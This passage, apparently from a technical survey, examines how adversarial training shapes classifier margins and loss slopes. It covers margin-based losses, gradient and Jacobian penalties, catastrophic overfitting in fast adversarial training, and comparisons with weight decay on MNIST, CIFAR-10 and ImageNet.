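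This happens because the points closest to the boundary come to dominate the gradient. Once the classifier labels every point correctly, the loss on each is roughly exp(−‖w‖₂ × margin). With ‖w‖₂ = 10, a point with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.0067, and a point with a margin of 1 has a loss about 150 times smaller.

The average margin can fall while the minimum margin rises. From zero weights, the first step of gradient descent points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and this direction has the largest average margin. In the example, training starts in the direction (4, 3)/5 and ends in the direction (2, 1)/√5, which raises the minimum margin from 0.550 to 0.559 and lowers the average from 0.625 to 0.615.

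Wu and Yu saw a much larger effect in a logistic regression trained to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, which a linear classifier can do without error. The minimum margin rose towards that of the support vector machine. The average margin on both training and test images dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. They found the same pattern in networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using estimated margins. They note that the minimum and average margins need not conflict on highly symmetric data.

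### The robust maximum-margin direction

Adversarial training changes the direction in which gradient descent drifts. Under a max-norm limit of c, the worst perturbation lowers every correct-label score by c‖w‖₁, as in the formula for linear models above. The robust maximum-margin direction is the weight vector w of length 1 that maximises

min over examples of [ y(w·x) ] − c‖w‖₁.

Equivalently, it is the ordinary L2 maximum-margin direction for an enlarged dataset that contains every allowed perturbation of every training point.

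In the example with c = 1/4, the ordinary direction (2, 1)/√5 has a lowest score of 0.559. The perturbation subtracts 0.25 × 3/√5 = 0.335, leaving a robust margin of 0.224. The direction (1, 0) has a smaller lowest score, 0.5, but loses only 0.25, so its robust margin is larger, at 0.25. The second entry of the first point is 1/4, which the perturbation can cancel completely. Putting weight on that entry therefore adds nothing to the first point's robust margin and uses up some of the vector's fixed length.

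In general, the robust direction's minimum L2 margin is no larger than the ordinary direction's, because the ordinary direction has the largest possible. To do at least as well under attack, the robust direction must therefore have an L1 norm that is no larger. The lowest score after the attack equals ‖w‖₁ × (minimum max-norm margin − c). Since the robust direction's score is at least as high and its L1 norm is no larger, its minimum max-norm margin must be at least as large as the ordinary direction's.

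Under an L2 attack of size c, by contrast, the robust direction is the ordinary maximum-margin direction, as long as c is smaller than the best possible minimum margin. This is because the attack subtracts c‖w‖₂ from every score, which equals c for every weight vector of length 1. In that case, adversarial and ordinary training have the same margin in the limit, although their margins may differ at any finite time. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2020) analyses gradient descent under both kinds of attack.

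#### How fast training gets there

For max-norm attacks, that earlier analysis needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of input entries. Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the robust maximum-margin direction if some linear classifier labels every allowed perturbation of the training data correctly. After t steps, the distance between the normalised weights and that direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t. The earlier bound was of order 1/√(ln t).

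They also proved that the new rate is the best possible, using the two-point example. When both weights are positive, the worst perturbation turns the points into (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). Both points increase the first weight, which grows like 4 ln t. Only the second point increases the second weight, and its effect keeps weakening, so that weight grows like 4 ln ln t. The ratio of the second weight to the first tends to zero, but very slowly. By this formula, the distance from the robust direction is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, while the ordinary direction is 0.46 away. A model trained for a realistic time can therefore be some distance from the classifier that the theorem describes.

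The loss can converge less reliably than the direction. On a fixed dataset that meets the condition, the adversarial loss falls roughly like 1/t, but Feng and Paudice proved that no such rate holds uniformly over datasets. For any radius c below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on c, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss also rises again infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, a step size proportional to T reduces the loss to order 1/T², apart from logarithmic factors, and after some point the loss never rises again.

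The bad dataset contains a single example, whose first entry is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ entries are 1/(4T²) each. These small entries are below the attack radius, so the best classifier ignores them, but gradient descent keeps moving their weights back and forth across zero. Although each weight is tiny, the attack exploits the sum of their absolute values, which outweighs the progress on the first entry. For T = 1,000 the example would need 16 trillion entries, so this is a limit on what one can prove for all datasets, not a prediction about typical ones.

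### What carries over to deep networks

The theory extends to networks, but with a weaker notion of margin. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number α multiplies its output by α to some fixed power L. An example is an L-layer network with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) and no constant terms. The normalised margin of a homogeneous network is its lowest correct-label score on the training set divided by ‖θ‖₂^L, where θ contains all the weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proves that gradient descent increases a close approximation of this quantity once the training loss is low enough.

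The limit satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) warns that such a point need not be a maximum-margin solution, and stresses that the maximisation takes place in weight space. The 2019 paper suggests that longer training may improve robustness, because the normalised margin is related to the L2 distance between an input and the boundary. Wu and Yu's results are evidence against this for the average example, since their networks' average margins kept falling after the training and test errors had levelled off.

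In *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, Lyu and Zhu (2022) extended the result to adversarial training of homogeneous networks. With L2 or max-norm perturbations, from either single-step or projected gradient attacks, any limiting direction of the weights meets the KKT conditions for maximising the margin of the adversarial examples. For deep linear networks on separable data, they proved that the product of the weight matrices approaches the maximum-margin direction of the unperturbed data. This matches the limit for L2 attacks on a plain linear classifier, but not the limit Feng and Paudice found for max-norm attacks.

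Many real networks are not homogeneous, because they have constant terms or connections that skip layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers a large class of nearly homogeneous networks.

The margin also depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) studies steepest descent, a family of methods in which the choice of norm determines which margin grows. It also cites experiments in which the robust error of adversarially trained networks on new data varied significantly with the choice of method. Adam, which most large networks use in some form, may not consistently favour any one margin. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that for linear networks with more than two layers, trained at a constant learning rate, no squared norm of the weights describes the margin that Adam maximises. The final direction depends on where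 training started. Theorems about gradient descent are therefore a poor guide to the margins of a network trained with Adam.

Robust accuracy is a more direct measurement. It estimates the share of test examples whose margins exceed the attack's radius, though it can be too high if the attack misses some adversarial examples. Wu and Yu compared normal and adversarial training under L2 attacks and found that adversarial training gave many more test images large margins. A small convolutional network on MNIST kept 22.6% of its test images correct at radius 2 after normal training and 87.5% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, another network kept 28.9% correct at radius 0.4 after normal training and 47.0% after adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 99.0% to 99.5% on MNIST but fell from 76.6% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10.

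### Rewarding the margin directly

Instead of fixing a radius, some methods put an estimate of the margin itself into the training objective.

#### A loss on the linearised distance

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, used the linearised distance. For an example with correct class y and a wrong class i, their penalty is

max{ 0, γ + (fᵢ − f_y) / ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f_y‖∗ },

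where f is a class's score, ∇f is its gradient with respect to the input and γ is the margin they want. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and the linearised distance to the boundary is 0.4. A correctly classified example then has a penalty of 0.1, and a misclassified one has a penalty of 0.9, because it must first reach the boundary and then go 0.5 beyond it. Examples with margins above γ have no penalty. The total penalty takes the sum or the maximum over the wrong classes.

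The same formula works for any hidden layer, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's activations. Elsayed and colleagues usually applied it to several layers at once and added a weighted cross-entropy loss, which made training converge faster. To save memory, they treated the gradient norm in the denominator as a constant when updating the weights. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

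On MNIST, they trained a network with four hidden layers on 55,000 images and used another 5,000 to choose settings. With all the data, the margin loss and cross-entropy both reached 99.4% test accuracy, and a hinge loss on the output reached 99.2%. The differences appeared when the data were poor:

- **Noisy labels.** They replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random wrong ones. At 80%, the L2 margin loss reached 96.4% and cross-entropy 93.9%. The L1 version also beat cross-entropy at every noise level, but the max-norm version was slightly worse than cross-entropy.
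- **Few examples.** They cut the training set to as few as 68 images. The margin losses beat cross-entropy at every size, by more as the set shrank, and the max-norm version led by about 3.7 points with 68 images.
- **Attacks.** Against max-norm perturbations of 0.1 computed on a different network, the best margin model reached 90% and cross-entropy 67%.

Penalising all the layers worked better than penalising only the input layer in every test, including the attacks, which act only on the input.

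On CIFAR-10, a 58-layer network reached a baseline accuracy of about 90% with every loss. The L2 and max-norm margin losses beat cross-entropy by 4 to 10 points across the noise levels. With 5% or 1% of the training data, the L1 version led by 2.5 points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the L1 margin loss and cross-entropy both reached about 78%. Under a single-step attack of radius 0.1, the margin model's accuracy was 44% and the cross-entropy model's was 33%.

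These results give modest support for using margins as a regulariser when data is scarce or mislabelled. The best norm changed from task to task. All the models in the small-data test on MNIST shared one random draw of training images, and 68 images is few enough for the draw to affect the results. The 5,000 labelled images used to choose settings are also far more than someone with 68 training examples would have.

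Elsayed and colleagues also trained their MNIST models adversarially. They saw no benefit for small training sets or noisy labels, and concluded that the robustness from adversarial training is very specific. They reported this in one sentence without accuracy figures, but it is a direct comparison with a margin loss that did improve generalisation.

#### Enlarging the smallest label-changing perturbation

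Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, replaced the one-step estimate with the DeepFool attack, which linearises the network, moves the input to the estimated boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. They allowed at most six steps and used the L2 length of the total perturbation as the estimated margin.

Their regulariser rewards longer perturbations for correctly classified examples and shorter ones for misclassified examples. Like the margin loss, it is added to the cross-entropy. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, they differentiated through the gradients inside the attack, so training could reduce the slope of the scores as well as widen the gap between them. This lowered the test error of a small MNIST network to 0.90%, compared with 1.46% when they held those gradients constant and 1.79% without the regulariser. Their own implementation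 of Elsayed and colleagues' method had a test error above 1.46%.

The table shows some of their results, with each network's average DeepFool distance on the test set as its margin:

| Dataset and network | Error, normal training | Error, with regulariser | Margin, normal training | Margin, with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 1.79% | 0.90% | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.87% | 0.56% | 1.07 | 2.21 |
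| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8.20% | 7.62% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96% | 5.75% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 26.70% | 26.54% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 23.54% | 0.82 | 1.74 |

The margin at least doubled in every row, but the share of errors removed ranged from half to about one in a hundred. Margin size is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy will improve, especially for large networks that already generalise well. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks with the regulariser, so the extra training may account for part of the small gain.

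The benefit was again larger with fewer training images or noisier labels. The regularised network trained on 20,000 MNIST images had an error of 1.54%, compared with 1.81% for a normally trained network that used all 60,000. When 55,000 of the 60,000 labels were random, the regularised network's error stayed below 10%, while the normal network's exceeded 40%. But each epoch took 6 to 14 times as long as an epoch of normal training and needed 2 to 4 times the memory.

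### A larger average can mean a smaller minimum

In Yan and colleagues' results, rewarding larger margins reduced error only when the reward favoured examples near the decision boundary. Rewarding the plain average distance over all examples raised the small MNIST network's error from 1.79% to 2.26%. Applying the same linear reward only to the closest examples in each batch lowered the error to 1.28%. Averaging over all examples, but using an exponential function to give less weight to those already far from the boundary, lowered it to 0.94%. Combining the two changes gave 0.90%.

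Maximising the plain average margin can make the smallest margin worse. For a linear classifier with equally many examples in each class, it gives a boundary perpendicular to the line between the two class centres. Every example has equal influence on this boundary, however far away it is, so a distant cluster can move the boundary closer to hard-to-classify examples. In the two-point example, the weights (4, 3)/5 have the largest average L2 margin but a smaller minimum margin than (2, 1)/√5.

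Yan and colleagues used a theorem by Xu and Mannor to motivate their focus on the closest examples. If every training example has a margin above γ, the difference between training and test error is at most of order √(K/n), where n is the number of examples and K is proportional to the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover the input space. A larger minimum margin allows larger balls and so reduces K, while the average margin does not appear in the bound. But K grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so for images the bound is far too large to predict an error rate.

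Wu and Yu drew the opposite conclusion because they had a different goal. They considered the average margin a better indicator of robustness and trained networks to increase it, capping each example's contribution. Their method rewards large margins in the last hidden layer and keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal, so that distances in that layer reflect distances between inputs. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average margin of a fully connected network from 0.17 to 0.54, while clean accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%. The orthogonality penalty alone lowered accuracy to 50.1%, so the penalty, rather than the reward for larger margins, seems to have caused the drop in accuracy.

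### Margins larger than robustness needs

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing excessive margin to achieve a better accuracy vs. robustness trade-off*, also objected that adversarial training pushes the boundary further than necessary along the directions of the attacks. A model needs a margin only slightly larger than ε to be robust at radius ε, and any further increase moves the boundary towards examples of other classes without adding robustness at that radius. To counter this, they add training examples that lie twice as far from the original input as the adversarial example does, and label them with the class they most easily turn into, which makes the boundary less likely to move that far.

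*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that average margins also fall during adversarial training, but later and less than in normal training. As the training radius grows, more examples have excessive margins in the direction of the attack. Adversarial examples made from inputs near the boundary then cross well into another class's region while keeping their original label. The paper suggests that this may be why clean accuracy falls, and proposes pushing the boundary more gently.

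Ding and colleagues criticised using one radius for every example, which makes this more likely. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) estimates a separate radius for each training example and enlarges it gradually. When the estimate exceeds the margin the example can have without taking space from another class, the boundary moves too far. Accuracy on the clean training images may not change, because the boundary has moved away from them, but accuracy on clean validation images falls. In the IMA experiments, validation accuracy declined gradually as the radii grew, which the paper attributes to overestimated margins.

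## What does it penalise in a deep network, and can weight decay do the same?

For small perturbations, adversarial training penalises how steeply a network's loss rises around each training input. Weight decay can't target this slope, because it shrinks the weights without regard to where the training inputs lie or how the weights combine. In two experiments on deep networks, penalties on weight size alone changed robustness or margins very little. But well-tuned weight decay makes networks considerably more robust when combined with adversarial training.

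### The slope of the loss

The first-order solution adds ε‖g‖∗ to the loss, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. In a classifier that turns its class scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

g = Jᵀ(p − e).

Here J, the Jacobian, is the table of slopes of every class score in every input entry. The vector p lists the predicted probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The penalty is therefore large where the scores are steep and the prediction is wrong or unsure. With two classes, it equals ε times the probability of the wrong class times the dual norm of the gradient of the score difference. In a linear model this gradient is w, so the penalty becomes the weight penalty of adversarial logistic regression, which fades as the probability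 of the wrong class falls. In a deep network J changes from input to input, so the penalty can flatten the function around the training data and leave it steep elsewhere.

Many methods penalise the square of the gradient norm instead. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square by replacing the fixed radius with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. An attacker can move an input any distance, but ‖r‖²/(2δ) is subtracted from the increase in loss that a perturbation r causes. To first order, the best attack moves the input by δ‖g‖∗ and has a net gain of (δ/2)‖g‖∗². If the loss curves upwards with a second derivative of at most C, the net gain is at most δ‖g‖∗²/(2(1 − δC)), provided δ is below 1/C.

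#### Double backpropagation and a cheaper substitute

Training with a gradient penalty requires the derivative of a derivative. Backpropagation first computes the input gradient, then a second pass goes back through that computation to find how each weight affects the gradient. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this method, double backpropagation, in 1991 to improve generalisation, more than twenty years before the work on adversarial examples.

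Double backpropagation is slow for large networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate the squared L2 norm from a second evaluation of the loss:

1. Run the network on x and backpropagate to the input to get g.
2. Divide g by its length to get a direction d, and treat d as a constant from then on.
3. Compute the loss again at x + hd, where h is a small distance (0.01 in their experiments).
4. Use ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)² as the estimate of ‖g‖₂², and backpropagate it to the weights along with the ordinary loss.

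For the gradient (3, −4), the direction d is (0.6, −0.8). A step of 0.01 along d raises a linear loss by 0.05, so the estimate of the squared gradient norm is (0.05/0.01)² = 25, which is correct. If the loss also curves upwards along d with a second derivative of 20, the rise is 0.051 and the estimate is 26.0. The estimate therefore includes some of the curvature. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage, because a robust network needs a loss that is both flat and nearly linear around its inputs. Moving x to x + hd is also the one-step worst-case L2 perturbation of radius h, so the method is close to adversarial training with a tiny radius. For max-norm attacks, the step follows the signs of the gradient instead, and the penalty is on the L1 norm.

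They compared this penalty with 7-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table gives errors on clean images and under max-norm attacks, with the best result from four attack methods for each of 1,000 images:

| Training | Clean error | Error at radius 2/255 | Error at radius 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
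| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |

The penalty gives much of the robustness of adversarial training in half the time, as the first-order argument predicts. But adversarial training with a radius of 2/255 had a lower error than both penalised networks in all three columns. The network with the weaker penalty had almost the same clean error, but its error was 8 points higher at the small radius and 16 points higher at the large one.

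The method's main advantage is that it scales to large datasets. On ImageNet, four consumer graphics cards trained a ResNet-50 with the stronger penalty in 34 hours, compared with 20 hours for normal training. The average L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attacks found rose from 0.55 to 1.75. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, also rose, from 6.9% to 10.3%.

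### The largest stretch of the network

A gradient penalty measures the slope of the loss in its steepest direction at the input itself. A multi-step attack recomputes the direction as it goes, and Roth and colleagues proved that this repeated search has a penalty of its own. It involves the operator norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch an input change:

‖J‖ₚ,q = the largest value of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1.

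The norm p measures changes to the input, and q measures changes to the scores. When both are L2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J. The standard way to compute it is the power method, which multiplies a vector by J, multiplies the result by Jᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. In a network, multiplying by J corresponds to a forward pass and multiplying by Jᵀ to a backward pass. A step of projected gradient ascent consists of the same two passes.

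A map that doubles the first of two inputs and leaves the second alone has an operator norm of 2. Suppose the search for the direction of largest stretch begins with a backward pass from the output direction (0.6, 0.8). The first input direction it finds is stretched by a factor of 1.75, the second by 1.98 and the third by almost exactly 2. According to Roth and colleagues, gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training protect poorly against iterative attacks because a single step is usually a bad approximation to the direction of largest stretch.

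Their theorem says that adversarial training is equivalent to adding a multiple of ‖J‖ₚ,q to the loss, with J evaluated at each training input, if all of these conditions hold:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the radius is so small that no allowed perturbation switches any unit on or off.
- The attack maximises the distance ‖f(x) − f(x + r)‖_q between the clean and perturbed scores, not the cross-entropy.
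- The norms p and q are each L1, L2 or the max norm.
- The step size of the attack goes to infinity, so that each step discards the previous direction, as the power method does.

Real adversarial training breaks most of these conditions, but the two methods still matched closely in experiments on CIFAR-10. Roth and colleagues trained some networks adversarially and others with a penalty on the largest singular value of J at each training input, choosing the penalty's strength so that both had the same clean accuracy. The two kinds of network were equally robust across a range of attack radii. In both, the Jacobian stayed roughly constant out to the radius used in training. Adversarial training therefore seems to produce the near-linearity that the theorem assumes. This effect was local, as units switched on and off less often near the data but not around random points far from it.

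### Protection against nearby distributions

Letting the whole data distribution shift also leads to the gradient penalty. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys methods that minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set, often the set of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, when it moves as little as possible. For order p, it is the p-th root of the average of (distance moved)ᵖ. When p is infinite, it is the longest distance that any probability moves. Suppose a training set has two examples, and one moves by 0.2. The distance between the original and shifted sets is 0.1 for p = 1, 0.14 for p = 2 and 0.2 for infinite p. Under a limit on the infinite-order distance, every example can move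 by the full limit, so training against the worst distribution within that limit is exactly adversarial training.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved that the worst expected loss within distance α equals the average training loss plus α times a summary of the gradient norms, plus an error that shrinks faster than α. The summary depends on p:

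| Order p | What the limit α applies to | First-order penalty | Penalty for two examples with gradient norms 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance moved | α × largest gradient norm | 3α |
| 2 | Root-mean-square distance | α × root-mean-square gradient norm | 2.24α |
| Infinite | Longest distance | α × mean gradient norm | 2α |

When p is small, the worst distribution concentrates the perturbation on the examples where the loss is steepest, so the penalty is concentrated there too. For linear classifiers with the hinge or logistic loss, the p = 1 case is exactly the loss plus α‖w‖∗, an ordinary norm penalty on the weights. This equivalence depends on a linear model having a single weight vector. In a deep network, the slope differs between inputs, and no fixed norm of the weights can replace it.

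The result holds asymptotically, as the radius shrinks to zero while the training set grows. For p above 1, it also requires the gradient of the loss to change smoothly with the input, a condition ReLU networks violate at their kinks. It covers only distributions within distance α in the chosen norm, which excludes many of the ways test data differ from training data.

### Where the first-order picture fails

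#### Curvature

The linear approximation can be poor even without hidden layers, because the cross-entropy is curved. In the earlier logistic regression example, the weights were (2, −1), the correct-label score was 1.5 and the max-norm radius was 0.2. The first-order penalty is 0.109, but the worst perturbation adds 0.140 to the loss. With weights four times as large, the penalty is 0.006 and the true increase is 0.024. The gradient is small because the model is confident, but the loss rises faster as the perturbation reduces that confidence.

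Finlay and Oberman turn this into a condition for robustness. Choose a threshold low enough that the prediction is always correct when the loss is below it. No perturbation of size ε can change the prediction if

(threshold − loss at x − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖∗ ≥ ε,

where ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within distance ε. A small gradient is not enough on its own. With a gap of 1 between the loss and the threshold and a gradient norm of 2, an input is safe at radius 0.1 if ω is 0.5, but the guarantee fails if ω is 0.9. Earlier defences that only shrank gradients were often no more robust than before. They defeated attacks that follow the gradient, but other attacks still found adversarial examples close by, an effect known as gradient masking.

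Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, make the same objection to training methods that rely on linearisation at moderate or large radii. Their method instead spreads each example over the whole region around it, giving more weight to points where the loss is higher.

#### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can also destroy the conditions that make one step adequate. Partway through training, a network's robustness to multi-step attacks can collapse to almost zero, while its clean accuracy stays high and it still resists the one-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes it as a central obstacle to adversarial training that uses little compute.

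*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method at radius 8/255 went from 45% accuracy under a 10-step attack to 0.5% within one epoch. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% in 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The examples with the smallest output margins tended to lose their robustness first. Accuracy under a 3-step attack rose to 86%, so that attack could not detect the problem.

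Over the same 100 batches, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and the 10-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The one-step perturbation had stopped raising the loss, so the network was effectively training on clean data. One-step adversarial training used as a regulariser therefore needs to be checked against a stronger attack, because the regularisation can vanish while the training loss looks normal.

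*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this collapse to the shape of the loss around each input. Early in training, the loss is almost linear. Shortly before the collapse, the decision boundary begins to bend around the clean and perturbed inputs, leaving a region between them that the network gets wrong. One collapsed network, trained at radius 8/255, resisted one-step perturbations of size 6/255 but not those of size 2/255. Training had lowered the loss at the distance where it always placed the perturbed input, but not throughout the region. *SORA* therefore varies the step size, taking larger steps when the loss is close to linear.

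Teymourian and colleagues also proposed using the cosine between the input gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the perturbed point as an early warning of a fall in robust accuracy. This takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes both gradients. If the loss were linear, the two gradients would be identical. In one run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before robust accuracy did.

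Pan's explanation concerns the weights. He compared the current weights with their exponential moving average, a running average that favours recent steps and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training objective by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. The objective therefore gives training almost no incentive to return to the robust weights. His remedy adds penalties on the difference between clean and perturbed scores and resets the weights to their average whenever validation robustness drops. Half of the runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. However, his theory assumes that the weights drift in no consistent direction. He reports that this assumption fails for plain one-step training, where the average eventually follows the weights and resetting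 doesn't help.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a third account, in which the network overfits to the one-step perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the network associates it with a label. The one-step perturbation depends on the correct label, so a network can lower its loss by recognising the perturbation instead of resisting it. This account is compatible with a bent loss surface.

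### What weight decay penalises instead

Weight decay has no inner search that could fail in this way, but the quantity it penalises is only loosely related to the slope of the function. Take a ReLU network with one input x and two hidden units, which computes

b₁·max(0, a₁x) + b₂·max(0, a₂x).

If all four weights are 1, the slope for positive x is 2. If b₂ is −1 instead, the units cancel and the slope is 0. The sum of the squared weights is 4 in both cases, so a steep function and a flat one can have the same weight norm. If all four weights are 1 again, multiplying a₁ by 10 and dividing b₁ by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the sum to about 102.

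Adversarial training and VAT, which compares a model's predictions at an input with its predictions at nearby inputs, both depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. So they assign the same penalty to any two sets of weights that compute the same function.

Weight decay is less arbitrary than the rescaling example suggests, because among weights that compute the same function, training with it favours those with the smallest penalty. For a fixed product ab, the sum a² + b² is smallest when the two weights have equal size, and it then equals 2|ab|. Once the layers are balanced, weight decay on this network penalises the sum of the units' absolute slopes. This limits the total slope, but the penalty is no smaller when the units' slopes cancel, and it counts a unit's slope even at inputs where there are no training data.

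The problem is worse in deeper networks. The Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices, with rows set to zero wherever units are off, so its largest singular value is at most the product of the largest singular values of those matrices. Roth and colleagues tested a penalty on the square of each layer's largest singular value. This is closer to the aim of adversarial training than weight decay is, because it limits how far each layer can stretch its input. At matched clean accuracy, the penalty left the Jacobian's singular values almost unchanged compared with normal training, and the networks were not substantially more robust. Estimating the penalty more precisely made no difference.

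They attribute this to the looseness of the bound. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes. Its steepest slope would be very large, so a global penalty mostly acts on the empty space between classes, where sharp changes do no harm.

#### Weight decay and margins

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) divided a network's output margin (the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score) by a measure of the network's complexity built mainly from the product of the layers' largest singular values. Without this normalisation, the margins of a network trained on CIFAR-10 looked much the same as those of a network trained on random labels. After normalisation, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins.

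They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of L2 weight decay. Weight decay did not visibly improve the distributions of normalised margins, which fits its small benefit for test error. They left open how to design a regulariser that does improve margins.

The finding rests on a visual comparison of plots for one network, and the normalised margin is not the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that weight decay makes deep networks generalise by widening their margins. In the same experiments, the gap between training and test error closely tracked the product of the largest singular values, but not the L2 norm of the weights.

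### The case for weight decay

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argue that weight decay is the sounder regulariser, because it does not specialise in one kind of perturbation. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose correct-label score equals ‖w‖₂ times d, where d is the L2 distance from the boundary (negative for misclassified inputs). Logistic regression and its L2 adversarial version then have the losses

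log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ d)) and log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ (d − ε))).

Adversarial training shifts every example by ε towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay reduces ‖w‖₂, which stretches the loss curve horizontally. When weight decay is strong, the curve is almost a straight line across the data, so every example influences the boundary about equally and the weights point from one class's average image towards the other's. Strong weight decay therefore favours a large average margin, while adversarial training concentrates on examples within or near ε of the boundary. If ε is too large, it moves almost all the examples to the wrong side, and training becomes unstable.

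They tested this by repeating Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST. The attack is the fast gradient sign method with a radius of 0.25, which is the exact worst case for a linear model:

| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' original model | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L2 weight decay, λ = 0.05, started from the difference of the class averages | about 4% | 59% |
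| L1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | 29% |

Goodfellow and colleagues had not tried weight decay on a linear model for this task, but it gave real protection. Among models with similar clean error, adversarial training protected best against the attack used in training. L1 weight decay came second, as one would expect for max-norm attacks.

The ranking of the models changed under a different attack, which set about 20 well-chosen pixels to white. This attack reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance. The unprotected model resisted it but failed against the gradient sign method, while the model with L2 weight decay held up reasonably well against both. Galloway and colleagues chose the pixels by looking at the weights of models tuned for max-norm attacks, which may have favoured the L2 model.

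They also disputed the claim that the adversarial penalty fades by itself. At radius 0.25 it stayed active for most of training and led to the same weights from every starting point. At radius 0.5 the model failed to train. This agrees with the formula for linear models, in which the penalty fades only for examples whose margin exceeds the radius.

Their evidence for deep networks is weaker, because their example of a network with weight decay also had 7-step adversarial training. It was a 4-layer convolutional network with about 0.4% as many weights as the large adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the large network was more accurate under max-norm attacks up to a radius of about 40/255, five times the usual size. The small network was more accurate when random swaps affected more than about 11% of the pixel values. With 26% swapped, its accuracy was 63.1%,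 compared with 31.7% for the large adversarially trained network and 15.4% for a normally trained large network. Size, architecture and weight decay all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

A cleaner test compared adversarially trained versions of the small network with and without weight decay. Weight decay added 3 to 6 points of accuracy under a 20-step attack for most radii below 16/255, and it also helped against random pixel swaps. This supports the paper's claim that the two methods complement each other, but not the stronger claim that weight decay is the better choice in a deep network, since none of the small networks was trained with weight decay alone.

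### Weight decay inside adversarial training

Later work found that the strength of weight decay matters more for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) trained large networks with coefficients of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. It lowered the learning rate earlier for the smaller values so that all the networks reached the same clean accuracy, but the network with the largest coefficient was still the most robust.

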